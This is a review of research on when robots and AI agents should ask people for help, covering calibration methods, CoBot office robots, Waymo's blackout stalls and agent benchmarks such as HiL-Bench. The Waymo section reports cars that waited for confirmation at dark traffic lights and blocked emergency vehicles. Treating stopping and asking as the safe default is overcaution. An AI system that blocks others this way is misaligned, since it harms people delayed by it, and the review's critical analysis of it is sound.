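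A robot's ability to tell clear instructions from ambiguous ones depends on its language model's probabilities, which *Introspective Planning* (2024) tries to improve. It gives the model a store of worked examples of reasoning, which guide it to be uncertain when the task is actually ambiguous. A comparison of GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2L suggests how many questions this could avoid, since the model with better probabilities asked 19 fewer per 100 tasks for equally good plans. But worked examples from an office kitchen would probably not prepare a model for the pancakes either.

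### Learning when to hand over

A robot can also use reinforcement learning to learn when to ask. In this method, a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The designer chooses what to reward rather than choosing a level of doubt.

Igbinedion (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, applied this to a simulated robot navigating unfamiliar buildings. The robot's navigation program reached its goal in 52 per cent of trials on its own. Igbinedion left that program unchanged and trained a small second network, which receives the program's processed camera image and decides at each step whether to carry on or hand over the controls. This network learns from the outcomes, without being told which views are confusing, where the navigation program tends to get stuck, such as dead ends and tight gaps.

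How often it asked depended on the penalty for asking:

| Penalty for asking | Steps taken by the helper | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 96% |
| Moderate | 30% | 91% |
| High | 13% | 62% |

Raising the helper's share of steps from 13 to 30 per cent increased the success rate by 28 percentage points, while raising it further to 71 per cent added only 5. The moderate penalty looks like the best choice only because the helper was a route-planning program, whose time did not matter. A person with other work might prefer the robot that asks at 13 per cent of steps, even though it fails more often.

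Igbinedion then tested the system in a simulated copy of a university building, with a real person who knew the place steering by joystick when the robot asked for help. The robot completed 1 of 14 trips alone and 13 of 14 with help at 23 per cent of steps. It asked for less help than in the earlier test, although it was far worse on its own, so its requests may not closely reflect how lost it is. The experiment also did not test handing over at random for the same share of steps, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from asking at the right moments rather than from having a good driver.

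### Learning whether help will help

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to take into account that asking for help is useful only if the person can get it out of difficulty. The robot explores unknown ground while a remote operator supervises. The operator can help by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to.

The robot's network receives a record of its recent movement and progress and a map of nearby obstacles. It estimates the long-term reward of asking and of carrying on, and picks the option with the higher estimate. During training, it also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and with the operator's help. Jiang and colleagues trained it on 134 recorded missions in simulated tunnels, with simulated operators modelled on the waypoints that 27 people had placed.

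The robot earns 1 point for each step that explores new ground and loses 1 for each step that doesn't. If it asks and the operator's help leads to progress, it earns between 6 and 11 points. If the help achieves nothing, it loses 1. If the operator ignores the request, the robot loses 1 point if it then manages by itself and gains 1 if it stays stuck. These rewards discourage useless requests but subtract nothing for the operator's time when the help works.

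Jiang and colleagues tested in simulation whether the operator's help caused the progress that followed it. They replayed each of 40 situations with and without the operator's waypoint, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with it. Robots often free themselves, so measuring only the progress after each request would overstate the effect of the help.

They then had 20 people, mostly novices, supervise a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions each. In one session the robot never asked for help. In another it followed a fixed rule, sending an alert when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the remaining session it used the learned policy. Throughout the sessions, participants also had to check the robot's photographs of objects.

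| Average result | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | 0 | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned policy, the robot asked less and explored more than with the fixed rule. Workload was highest when it never asked. Participants said that alerts spared them from watching the robot constantly while they checked photographs. Someone responsible for a robot has to watch it unless it reliably calls when it is stuck. A bystander wasn't watching the robot in the first place, so alerts don't give them this benefit.

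Participants didn't rate the learned alerts as significantly more useful than the fixed ones, or trust the robot significantly more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the fixed rule was easier to understand, because it sent an alert when the robot had visibly stopped. More than a third of the learned policy's alerts didn't lead to both help and progress. On the real robot, the learned policy was compared only with the fixed rule. In simulation, it was also compared with a stronger rule, which asked for help whenever the robot was predicted to make little progress alone and to benefit somewhat from help. With novice helpers, the robot explored 190 square metres under the fixed rule, 205 under the stronger rule and 217 under the learned policy, so those two predictions alone account for more than half of the learned policy's gain over the fixed rule.

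### Asking before the supervisor steps in

In Mangalindan and colleagues' simulated grocery-shelf task, the robot decided whether to ask based on how much it estimated the student trusted it. It asked on every hard shelf unless it estimated the probability that the student's trust was high at above 0.73.

That threshold follows almost entirely from the points at stake on the current shelf. A success earned 3 points and a failure lost 4, so with a 75 per cent success rate, an attempt was worth an average of 1.25 points if the student allowed it. An interrupted attempt earned nothing. On hard shelves, students with high trust allowed 94 per cent of attempts and students with low trust allowed 43 per cent, so trying was worth an average of 1.18 points with high trust and 0.54 with low trust. Asking was always worth 1 point, so asking and trying are worth the same when the probability of high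 trust is about 0.73.

Mangalindan and colleagues say their robot asks partly to build trust for later. But the break-even point is the same when any later benefit is left out, so trust-building seems to have had little influence on when the robot asked. It asked mostly when the student would probably have taken over anyway. This is sensible where a supervisor is watching, but it makes asking depend on the person's willingness to interrupt. A student who trusted the robot too much would therefore get fewer requests on the shelves where it fails a quarter of the time.

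### Two tools for reaching a person

An agent can decide when to ask without estimating its own doubt, by waiting until it fails. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) had an agent in the computer game Minecraft consult a human expert only after more than three failed attempts at a step. This works when the agent can see that it has failed and can try again. A robot that has poured the wrong milk down the sink can't try again, and may never learn that it made a mistake.

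Thea, the robot harness that Wang and colleagues built, also has no numerical threshold. The language model that controls it has instructions to ask when what it has been told and what it can see are "genuinely insufficient". The model reaches the user through two tools, which appear in the same list as its tools for driving and grasping. *query_user* sends a question, which can include camera views and point to particular objects, and waits for the reply. *notify_user* sends a message while the robot carries on.

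Before asking, the model checks a map that lists each object, its position and when the robot last saw it. If the user wants the red cup and the map lists three cups but not their colours, the model can retrieve a stored picture of each one. If an object isn't on the map, the model doesn't assume that it isn't in the room.

Wang and colleagues published logs of Thea at work. In one, a user asked for a bottle of water. The robot drove to the pantry, moved 80 centimetres closer for a better view and saw several drinks but no plain water. It asked which drink to bring, and the user chose orange juice. Asking seems right because the robot could not have learned from the pantry what the user would like instead.

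In another log, a user wanted a power bank that wasn't on the map. The robot drove to a cabinet, opened and closed the upper drawer, and found the power bank in the lower one. It never asked where to look, although the user may well have known. A robot takes much longer to search a drawer than a software agent takes to search a file, so asking only as a last resort can waste time. If the user is free and likely to know, the robot should probably ask first.

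In the third log, the robot notified the user instead of asking. It waited until the user had left the desk, then checked its rules for tidying. It identified an empty juice bottle as rubbish and left alone everything it was unsure about. It sent a message saying it would throw the bottle away, and did so without waiting for a reply. The user could have stopped it only by reading the message within the robot's next few actions. A notification gives the user much less control than a question does, though this hardly matters for an empty bottle.

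These logs show that Thea can ask at a suitable moment, but not how often it does. Wang and colleagues compared its success rate with those of five other systems on fetching and carrying tasks, running each system 15 or 20 times per task. Thea did best at every level of difficulty, and its lead grew as the tasks got harder. But the instructions named what to move and where, so the comparison mainly tested how well the robot recovered from failed grasps.

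They also tested the part of Thea that judges whether an action has worked. It was right about 84 of 90 moments from robot trials. In all six errors, it reported success when the robot had failed or hadn't finished. A robot won't ask for help with a failure it has judged a success, so two of the 30 failures in the test would have gone unreported, however good the robot's rule for asking.

### A helper who is always there and always right

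Laboratory tasks have known right answers, so researchers can count the needless questions and the wrong guesses a robot made without asking. To keep that count simple, they usually assume an ideal helper. Ren and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the person answers every question correctly. Igbinedion trained the navigation robot with a helper that always knew the shortest route, and Jiang and colleagues' simulated operators responded at once, although some gave poor advice. The students in Mangalindan and colleagues' study took over every time the robot asked.

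These assumptions matter most for a robot that asks often. KnowNo's kitchen robot asked in 67 per cent of tasks and planned correctly in 87 per cent. If the person had chosen wrongly one time in ten, up to 7 in every 100 tasks would have gone wrong, enough to bring the share of correct plans below the 85 per cent target. If one question in three had gone unanswered, as could easily happen where helpers are absent or busy, about 22 in every 100 tasks would have stalled.

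A stricter target doesn't solve this, because it lowers the cut-off and so makes the robot ask the same unreliable person more questions. Some of those questions will be about actions the robot would have got right 95 per cent of the time, and a helper who is right 90 per cent of the time will do worse. Ren and colleagues suggest building human error into the calibration. A robot could do that by recording the answers people give it and the times nobody answers.

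The people in these experiments had also volunteered to help the robots for the session, so none of the robots had to find a helper, persuade anyone or decide how long to wait. A robot that has to stop somebody in a corridor may need a higher level of doubt before asking than one helped by a volunteer at a control screen.

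## Robots in offices and on streets: what happened when they asked

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked for years on how a robot can find its own helpers. They used CoBot, a wheeled robot that delivers messages and carries things around an office building. CoBot has no arms, so it can't press a lift button or pick up a cup of coffee. By 2015 there were four of these robots. *CoBots* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2015) reports that they had driven more than 1,000 kilometres in three years.

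### When a lost robot should ask the way

An early CoBot accompanied visitors to their meetings. It worked out its position from WiFi signals and sometimes got lost. In *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010) let it ask the visitor where it was, and the visitor answered by tapping the right spot on a map. They compared several rules for asking on an 818-metre route with twelve meetings.

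The rules relied on two warning signs. Either the robot's estimates of its position varied by more than about two metres, or it was unsure of its next move because some of its likely positions required a turn and others required driving straight on.

| When the robot asked | Questions | Seconds driving | Seconds waiting for answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1,666 | 0 |
| Unsure of both position and next move | 8 | 1,547 | 64 |
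| Unsure of position | 25 | 1,523 | 200 |
| Unsure of next move | 38 | 1,495 | 304 |
| Unsure of either | 62 | 1,511 | 496 |

In the strictest version, the robot asked eight questions, which cut driving time by 119 seconds because it backtracked less, but added 64 seconds of waiting. In the loosest version, it asked 54 more questions, which cut driving time by only another 36 seconds and added another 432 seconds of waiting.

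Some of the extra questions were unnecessary. In a long corridor, the robot may not know how far along it is, but it will keep going either way, so the answer doesn't affect what it does. The strictest version never asked in a corridor.

Five real visitors then followed CoBot to four meetings each. Four thought it asked too many questions, but four also said they would use it again. The one who wouldn't said they would if it asked fewer questions. The visitors got something in return for their answers, since the robot showed them the way and arranged drinks.

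### Waiting by the lift

A later version, CoBot-2, worked for everyone on four floors of the building. To change floors, it asked someone to press the call button, say which lift was arriving, hold the door, press the button for its floor and tell it when they got there. A person who was about to take the lift anyway could do this with little extra effort. If the person named the wrong floor, the robot noticed after getting out, then tried again. The researchers also wrote software that read the floor number from the lift's display, so the robot would need to ask only when it couldn't read the number reliably.

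Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, in *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*, describe two weeks in which CoBot-2 ran for two hours every weekday. More than 100 people registered to use it, and it completed 140 tasks, including deliveries of post, snacks and money that people owed each other. The tasks took 9 hours and 13 minutes in total. The robot spent almost a third of that time waiting for people: 62 minutes for help with the lift, 78 minutes at the start and end of tasks, and 36 minutes for someone to move out of its way.

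Of the 140 tasks, 66 involved the lift, and the robot waited just under a minute on average for help there. This was surprisingly short, because Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, had observed that somebody used the lift about every five minutes on one floor and every ten on another. They attributed the short wait to curiosity, because people were following the robot around to see what it did.

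If nobody helped CoBot-2 within five minutes, it emailed the research group. It rarely had to, but a company with hundreds of robots would need to employ people to read those emails.

### Which office to try

A mobile robot that needs help with a lift can go and fetch someone if nobody comes. Rosenthal and Veloso surveyed 50 people about this through a university website that advertises studies. Most thought the robot should check for someone at the lift before it disturbed anyone in an office. For help with making coffee, 80 per cent wanted it to check the kitchen first.

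Most participants said they would walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17 per cent would come from anywhere in the building. Their willingness depended on whether they were in a meeting, how recently the robot had last asked them, how often it had asked that week, and whether the trip was necessary. If they reached the lift and found it empty, 69 per cent would help again within eight hours, compared with 47 per cent if somebody already there could have helped.

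These are answers to a questionnaire with 100 questions about imaginary situations, and people may behave differently when a robot appears at the door. But the survey gave Rosenthal and Veloso a list of things to include in a formula for choosing an office. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost of trying an office is

T + a[Q + w(B + uN + (1 − e)(X + F)) + (1 − w)F] + (1 − a)F

T is the cost of driving to the office, and a is the probability that someone is there. Q is the cost of asking that person, which is higher if they are busy or have helped recently. They agree with probability w, and B is then the cost of the walk back to the lift. With probability u, somebody else is already at the lift, and N is the cost of the helper's annoyance at the wasted trip. The helper knows what to do with probability e, and X is the cost of a failed attempt. F is the cost of looking elsewhere.

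Suppose two offices are both occupied, nobody is at the lift and anyone can press a button. The formula simplifies to T + Q + wB + (1 − w)F. Let Q be 2 and F be 20. For the nearer office, T and B are 1, but the robot asked its occupant yesterday, so w is only 0.3 and the expected cost is 17.3. For the farther office, T and B are 3 and w is 0.8, which gives an expected cost of 11.4, so the robot should drive past the nearer office and ask at the farther one.

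The exact value of F depends on which offices remain and the order in which the robot would try them. Calculating this takes too much computation in a building with many offices, so CoBot used a fixed high value. The estimate of w is based on how each person has responded before, so the robot tends to choose those who have been most willing to help. Only the terms for recent and frequent requests stop it from asking the same person every day.

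### How long to wait before leaving

The robot also has to decide when to stop waiting at the lift. Rosenthal and Veloso first modelled people's arrivals as random events at a steady rate, but with that model the robot never left. The expected remaining wait is the same after ten minutes as at the start, so a robot programmed only to save time would either leave at once or wait forever.

CoBot uses a rule from the ski-rental problem to decide how long to wait for help at the lift. In that problem, a skier doesn't know how many days they will ski, and must decide each day whether to rent skis again or buy a pair. If a pair costs as much as ten days' rent, the skier should rent for ten days and then buy. They will never spend more than twice what they would have spent if they had known how many days they would ski. Similarly, CoBot waits at the lift for about as long as it would take to fetch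 someone from an office, and then goes to fetch someone. If fetching someone takes three minutes, CoBot gets help within six, and it doesn't need to know how often people use the lift.

In a simulation with 28 offices, a robot that went straight to an office almost always found help in under three minutes, while one that waited at the lift took five or ten minutes on average, depending on the floor. With the ski-rental rule, the time fell between the two. Compared with going straight to an office, the rule halved office visits on the busier floor and cut them by 20 per cent on the quieter one. That is about what one would expect, since a robot waiting three minutes would meet somebody about 45 per cent of the time on the busier floor and 26 per cent on the quieter one.

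When the real robot used the rule, it waited an average of 190 seconds before it went to look for someone. Rosenthal and Veloso say the novelty had worn off by this second phase. That is plausible, but the earlier figure of one minute measured how long people took to help, whereas the robot's wait before it went looking depends largely on the rule itself. They call this phase preliminary and don't report how many office workers agreed to come, so it shows that the method runs on a real robot but not that it suits the people in the offices.

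A university in Hannover made a fairer comparison. *Behavior-Tree-Based Person Search* used a robot that knew from two days of observation where people tended to be, and tested several strategies in 588 runs over a working week. The researchers alternated between strategies, so novelty and busy periods should have affected them all about equally. *Behavior-Tree-Based Person Search for Symbiotic Autonomous Mobile Robot Tasks* gives these results:

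| Where the robot needed help | Strategy | Found someone | Average seconds to find them and return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet storeroom | Planned mix of waiting and searching | 99% | 121 |
| Quiet storeroom | Search without waiting | 88% | 115 |
| Quiet storeroom | Wait at the busiest spot on the floor | 63% | 101 |
| Quiet storeroom | Wait at a busy spot nearby | 66% | 89 |
| Cafeteria entrance | Planned mix of waiting and searching | 91% | 36 |
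| Cafeteria entrance | Search without waiting | 90% | 63 |

The times cover only successful runs. Each failure took more than 200 seconds, so leaving failures out makes the strategies that often failed look faster than they were. At the storeroom, every strategy that involved moving worked significantly better than waiting at the door. At the cafeteria, the planned mix began with a wait on the spot, and this nearly halved the time. But the robot counted a person as found if they stayed within two metres of it for three seconds. It didn't ask them for anything, so the experiment measured how quickly a robot can reach people but not whether they would help.

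### Using the web to decide where to ask

CoBot also had to fetch things it could neither recognise nor pick up. To fetch a coffee, for example, it had to drive to a likely room and ask a person there to put one on it. Each wrong room meant asking someone who couldn't help, so a good guess about where to go would save time and bother fewer people.

In *Using the Web to Interactively Learn to Find Objects* (2012), Samadi, Kollar and Veloso had the robot look up the likely room. Their program, ObjectEval, searched the web for the object together with each type of room, such as "papers" and "printer room". It took the first 20 pages, extracted the words around the search terms and used a trained classifier to decide which type of room each page was about. If the classifier assigned three of four extracts to the printer room, that room's probability was 0.75.

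The program gave coffee a 72 per cent chance of being in the kitchen. For "cup", it rated the bathroom as more likely, as might be true in a hotel. Using "coffee cup" instead fixed this, giving the kitchen a 73 per cent chance. The program also placed correction fluid in the bathroom, and no obvious rewording would have fixed that.

ObjectEval then weighed the probability for each room against the distance and the number of times the robot would have to ask people for something. A search in one room took two questions, and a trip between floors took five. The program also kept a record of earlier searches, and scored a room 1 if the object had been there before, 0.5 if the robot hadn't checked it and 0 if people had said the object wasn't there.

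In a simulated building with 290 rooms and other spaces, a robot that considered only distance and the number of questions needed an average of 71.5 interactions with people to find an object. With web searches and some training examples, it needed 28.7. A version that started without those examples and learned from the places where it found things needed 20.5. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but background knowledge clearly reduced the number of interactions. The best version found 80 per cent of objects within five stops, compared with 39 per cent for the robot without web searches.

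The robot could learn from the web that coffee is usually in kitchens, but only a person there could tell it whether any was left. Samadi and colleagues demonstrated the whole process on the real robot with a single request for coffee, so the figures for saved questions come from simulation alone.

### Strangers on the street

The people who helped CoBot had reasons to help that a passer-by in the street lacks: they worked in its building, met it repeatedly and could send it on errands of their own. Rosenthal and Veloso point out that earlier work on robots asking passers-by, including Weiss and colleagues' *Robots Asking for Directions* (2010), largely assumed that help would be available wherever the robot was, or that the robot could wait for it.

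A busy street is a good place for a robot to ask for directions. Many people there know the answer and can give it without changing their route, and if one person doesn't reply, the robot can ask the next.

A delivery robot stuck in snow or at a kerb is in a harder position than CoBot, because it can't drive off to find a helper. It also needs physical effort that a passer-by wasn't planning to make, whereas the person at the lift was going to press a button anyway. Whether or not it is fair to ask, a company can't count on such help at night or in the worst weather, when its robots are most likely to need it.

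CoBot's waiting rule still applies in a modified form. The robot could wait for a passer-by for about as long as a paid worker would take to arrive, and then call the worker. It should wait less if it is blocking the pavement, because it then also delays people in wheelchairs or with prams. A video of someone freeing a robot doesn't show how long it had been stuck, so to learn whether strangers are willing to help, a company would have to count the people who walked past as well as those who stopped.

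### Waymo's cars in a blackout

Waymo's cars can ask the company's remote assistants questions, so they don't have to rely on passers-by. That arrangement broke down in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes they also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) says the cars wait until an assistant has dealt with the request, which usually happens promptly. On the day of the outage, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights, according to its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

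According to Waymo, the cars had no notable trouble in the first few hours. At about 5 pm, their requests for confirmation rose well above the usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for replies. At about 5.55 pm, the company suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to their depots.

A modest surge can cause this. Suppose a team can answer 100 requests a minute and receives 110. The backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and each new request takes three minutes to reach the front of the queue, even though every assistant is working at full speed. The waiting cars also hold up traffic, including other robotaxis.

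Each request was reasonable by itself. It makes sense for a car to check before it crosses a junction with no working lights if the answer takes a few seconds, but if it takes many minutes, the car may do more harm by standing there than by proceeding without an answer. A good rule for asking would therefore take account of the queue, as the models of shared attention do. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune that the fault lay in an "operational management failure" and not in the cars' software. But the rule that made so many cars ask at once was in the software, so the two can't be fully separated.

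The city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives a more critical account of the early hours. It records that the first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2.20 pm, had to move a Waymo car out of the way of other fire engines. Another car held up an ambulance that set out at 5.14 pm and arrived 40 minutes late. A third blocked a fire engine on its way to a different fire. One of the city's public transport vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes.

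City dispatchers also had to wait for help. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. Most reports of trouble came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides, because the cars still had to drive back past the same dark traffic lights.

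### Stops are not cars

The size of the breakdown depends on what one counts. An account of a city hearing by SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, says that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. That seems high, since Euronews counts just over 1,500 of the company's cars in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix combined.

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and together they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The transportation authority evidently got its number by counting stops as cars. The Voice of San Francisco confirmed with the company that just over 800 cars had entered the area and that some had stopped more than once.

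Even the figure of 1,593 doesn't accurately count the cars left waiting for an answer. The regulator's definition covers stops in which a car can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo says only an expert review of each stop could show whether the help was necessary. The total may also include cars stuck in ordinary traffic jams. It leaves out waits of less than two minutes and counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one.

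After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car by hand after the rest, which numbered 63 according to SFCTA. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves, but city records showed at least four such incidents. The city thinks its own figure is too low because its staff had more urgent work than filling in forms.

SFMTA also counted 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars that Saturday, up from 6 the Saturday before. Emergency calls overall rose by only about 40 per cent, so a general increase in calls can't explain the whole rise. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the cars' questions from that of the blackout, which would have caused jams with human drivers too. Figures for another company's driverless cars on the same streets would have helped. The regulator asked whether other companies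 had had similar stoppages, but Waymo didn't answer that in its filing.

Waymo released even these numbers only after some pressure. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company's representative told the regulator on 9 January that the number of stalled cars was a trade secret. Waymo released it three weeks later. The city still doesn't know where the cars stopped or for how long, which it would need to know to judge whether they were a nuisance or a danger.

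### One answer for the whole fleet

Waymo says it adopted the confirmation checks out of caution when it had far fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its main change since December is to notify the cars when a whole region has lost power. At the hearing on 2 March, a Waymo product director said that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark lights, so that it can react sooner.

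Hundreds of cars had asked the same question separately. With this change, the company answers it once and sends the answer to all of them. That makes sense wherever many agents lack the same piece of information, but it also sends any mistake to every car. If someone marks the wrong district as blacked out, the cars there will ask for fewer checks at a light that has failed for some other reason. The change can't be properly tested until another large blackout, and it won't help with an emergency that raises a different question, such as an earthquake that leaves rubble in the road.

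City supervisors asked for more staff as well. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond, or how many remote staff it has for each car in service. Waymo had already published figures of about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. Its cars complete about 40 trips a minute. If every trip produced one request, each assistant would receive one roughly every 1 minute and 45 seconds, which is manageable if most requests take seconds to answer. During a crisis in one city, the same staff also have to serve all the other cities.

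### How often robotaxis ask

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that run driverless vehicles and asked how often their vehicles call on remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven refused to say.

Their replies do show differences in how the vehicles ask. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that if one of Aurora's driverless trucks gets no answer, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. An unanswered question then delays a delivery but need not block a road. Pulling over is easier on a motorway with a hard shoulder than at a city junction.

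Waymo told the senator in its letter that its cars may ask for help as an extra precaution even when they can confidently proceed, and that in the vast majority of cases the car settles the matter before anyone replies. Having the car ask early, keep working on the problem and drop the question if it finds the answer is a good use of paid staff in ordinary conditions. But most requests turn out to be unnecessary, which is harmless only while there are assistants to spare. At a dark traffic light, by contrast, the car stayed put until it got a reply.

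Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. This is a fair point, since a cautious car that asks early would look worse than a reckless one that never asks. But Markey had also asked what share of requests led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would help show how often the questions were worth asking. The company says that requests per mile have fallen materially over time, but nobody outside it can check this.

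People can also give a car the wrong answer. Markey's report cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus while the bus's stop sign was out. All seven companies had said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. One case doesn't show how often assistants are wrong, but it does show that a car won't always reject bad advice. A car that asks for help because it can't interpret a scene may also be unable to tell that the answer is wrong.

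### What it costs to have a door shut

Press reports give some pay figures for the door-closing jobs Waymo offers delivery drivers in Atlanta. The Star's *Waymo tries finding DoorDash drivers to shut open robotaxi doors* (2026) describes an $11.25 offer from DoorDash that involved no pickup or delivery. Fortune (2026) mentions an initial payment of $6.25 for accepting such a job. In Los Angeles, workers on a roadside-assistance platform have received offers of up to $24.

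These offers are informative because most field studies of robots asking for help involve no payment. Waymo must think getting a stranded car moving is worth at least what it pays. A driver who accepts must think the money is worth the trouble, including the drive to the car, which probably takes much longer than shutting the door. A driver who is busy or too far away can ignore the notification without refusing anyone face to face.

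The amounts still aren't a general price for interrupting people. They come from screenshots and press reports of particular offers, which don't show how many drivers declined or how long the cars waited. The drivers had also signed up to receive paid jobs on their phones, while an office worker interrupted mid-task might want much more than $11.25 to close a car door. Waymo and DoorDash say open doors are rare, and Waymo's future cars should be able to close their own.

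## Benchmarks with simulated people: whether software agents ask

Most tests of whether software agents ask for help use a program in place of the user, so researchers can run the same task thousands of times and check each result against a known solution.

### Removing a fact from a task that agents can do

The researchers start with a task that agents can already complete and remove a necessary fact from the instructions. They then give the agent a tool to ask a simulated person who knows that fact. If an agent succeeds with full instructions, fails without the fact, and succeeds again once it can ask, then asking is probably why it succeeded.

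Some facts don't matter, because agents can work them out from the rest of the task. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, built a program that tests for this. A language model first splits a task's instructions into pieces. It scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality, meaning how likely the task is to fail without it, and for guessability, meaning how easily an agent could infer it. The two scores give a priority:

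priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A piece that the task requires but an agent might guess has a priority of 0.5. The program deletes one or two high-priority pieces, and agents attempt the shortened task several times. The gap is critical if every attempt fails and harmless if the agents always succeed in the same way. Gaps where some attempts succeed and the results vary fall in between.

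Some deletions produce a different task that is still complete. For example, removing the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request for all users. Pu and colleagues discard these cases because the agent has no missing information to notice.

They made 285 tasks this way from three existing benchmarks. One of them, TheAgentCompany, places an agent in a simulated software company, where it browses internal websites, writes code and may have to message simulated colleagues. In the LHAW version, the agent also has a tool for asking a simulated user who has the missing fact. Agents often fail at this company's work even with full instructions, which makes it hard to tell from a failure whether the agent should have asked. Leading models completed only 7 of 33 tasks involving the company's file store, so Pu and colleagues chose 13 tasks on which agents got at least halfway.

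### HiL-Bench: gaps that guessing can't fill

People created the gaps in HiL-Bench, which was released in April 2026. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes 300 tasks with 1,131 gaps in total, three to five in each task. Half of the tasks are changes to real software projects, and half are questions that the agent must answer by querying a database.

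Missing information accounts for 42 per cent of the gaps. One task is to count "quick pit stops", but it doesn't specify how quick a stop has to be. Another 36 per cent are ambiguous requests, such as one about countries in the Middle East, which users would list differently. The remaining 22 per cent are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on schools in northern California where the schools named are in the south.

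Trinh and colleagues took several steps to make sure that agents couldn't get past a gap without asking. Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill from the project's files, and any that an experienced programmer would guess, such as the usual three retries after a failed connection. The team also ran models on every task without the tool for asking, and kept only those that the models solved at most 5 per cent of the time. At least one model had to solve nearly all the tasks when given the missing information, so that failures would come from the gaps and not from the difficulty of the work.

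Most of the gaps appear only once the agent has started. An agent asked to list overcrowded schools has to look through the database to discover that nothing there defines "overcrowded". To check this, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the request and a way to ask questions, but no access to the database. It found 11 per cent of the gaps, compared with 61 per cent when it could explore the database. Contradictions were the least affected, because they often appear in the request itself.

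The simulated person is a language model that compares each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets one of them, the model gives the agent a prepared answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". In a check against human judgements, 97 per cent of the questions the model accepted were relevant, but it rejected about one in eleven relevant questions.

### Scoring the questions with Ask-F1

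Counting the gaps an agent finds would reward asking about everything. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions uncover. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the paper's example, an agent puts 50 questions and finds four of a task's five gaps. Its recall is 80 per cent, but only 4 of the 50 questions were on target, so its precision is 8 per cent:

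Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 0.145

The agent scores 14.5 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give it 44 per cent. If it had found the same four gaps with only five questions, it would have scored 80 per cent.

Ask-F1 does not weigh the harm of missing a gap against the harm of asking an unnecessary question. Suppose one agent asks two good questions and misses the other three gaps, while a second agent finds all five gaps with twelve questions. They score 57 and 59 per cent. But the first agent will get the task wrong, because a correct solution depends on filling every gap, while the second has everything it needs. A decision model would weigh seven wasted questions against a wrong result, and for most work it would rate the second agent much higher.

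### What the first models did

Trinh and colleagues tested four models from early 2026. A task counts as solved here if the model got it right at least once in three attempts.

| | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps found | Questions on target | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
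| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
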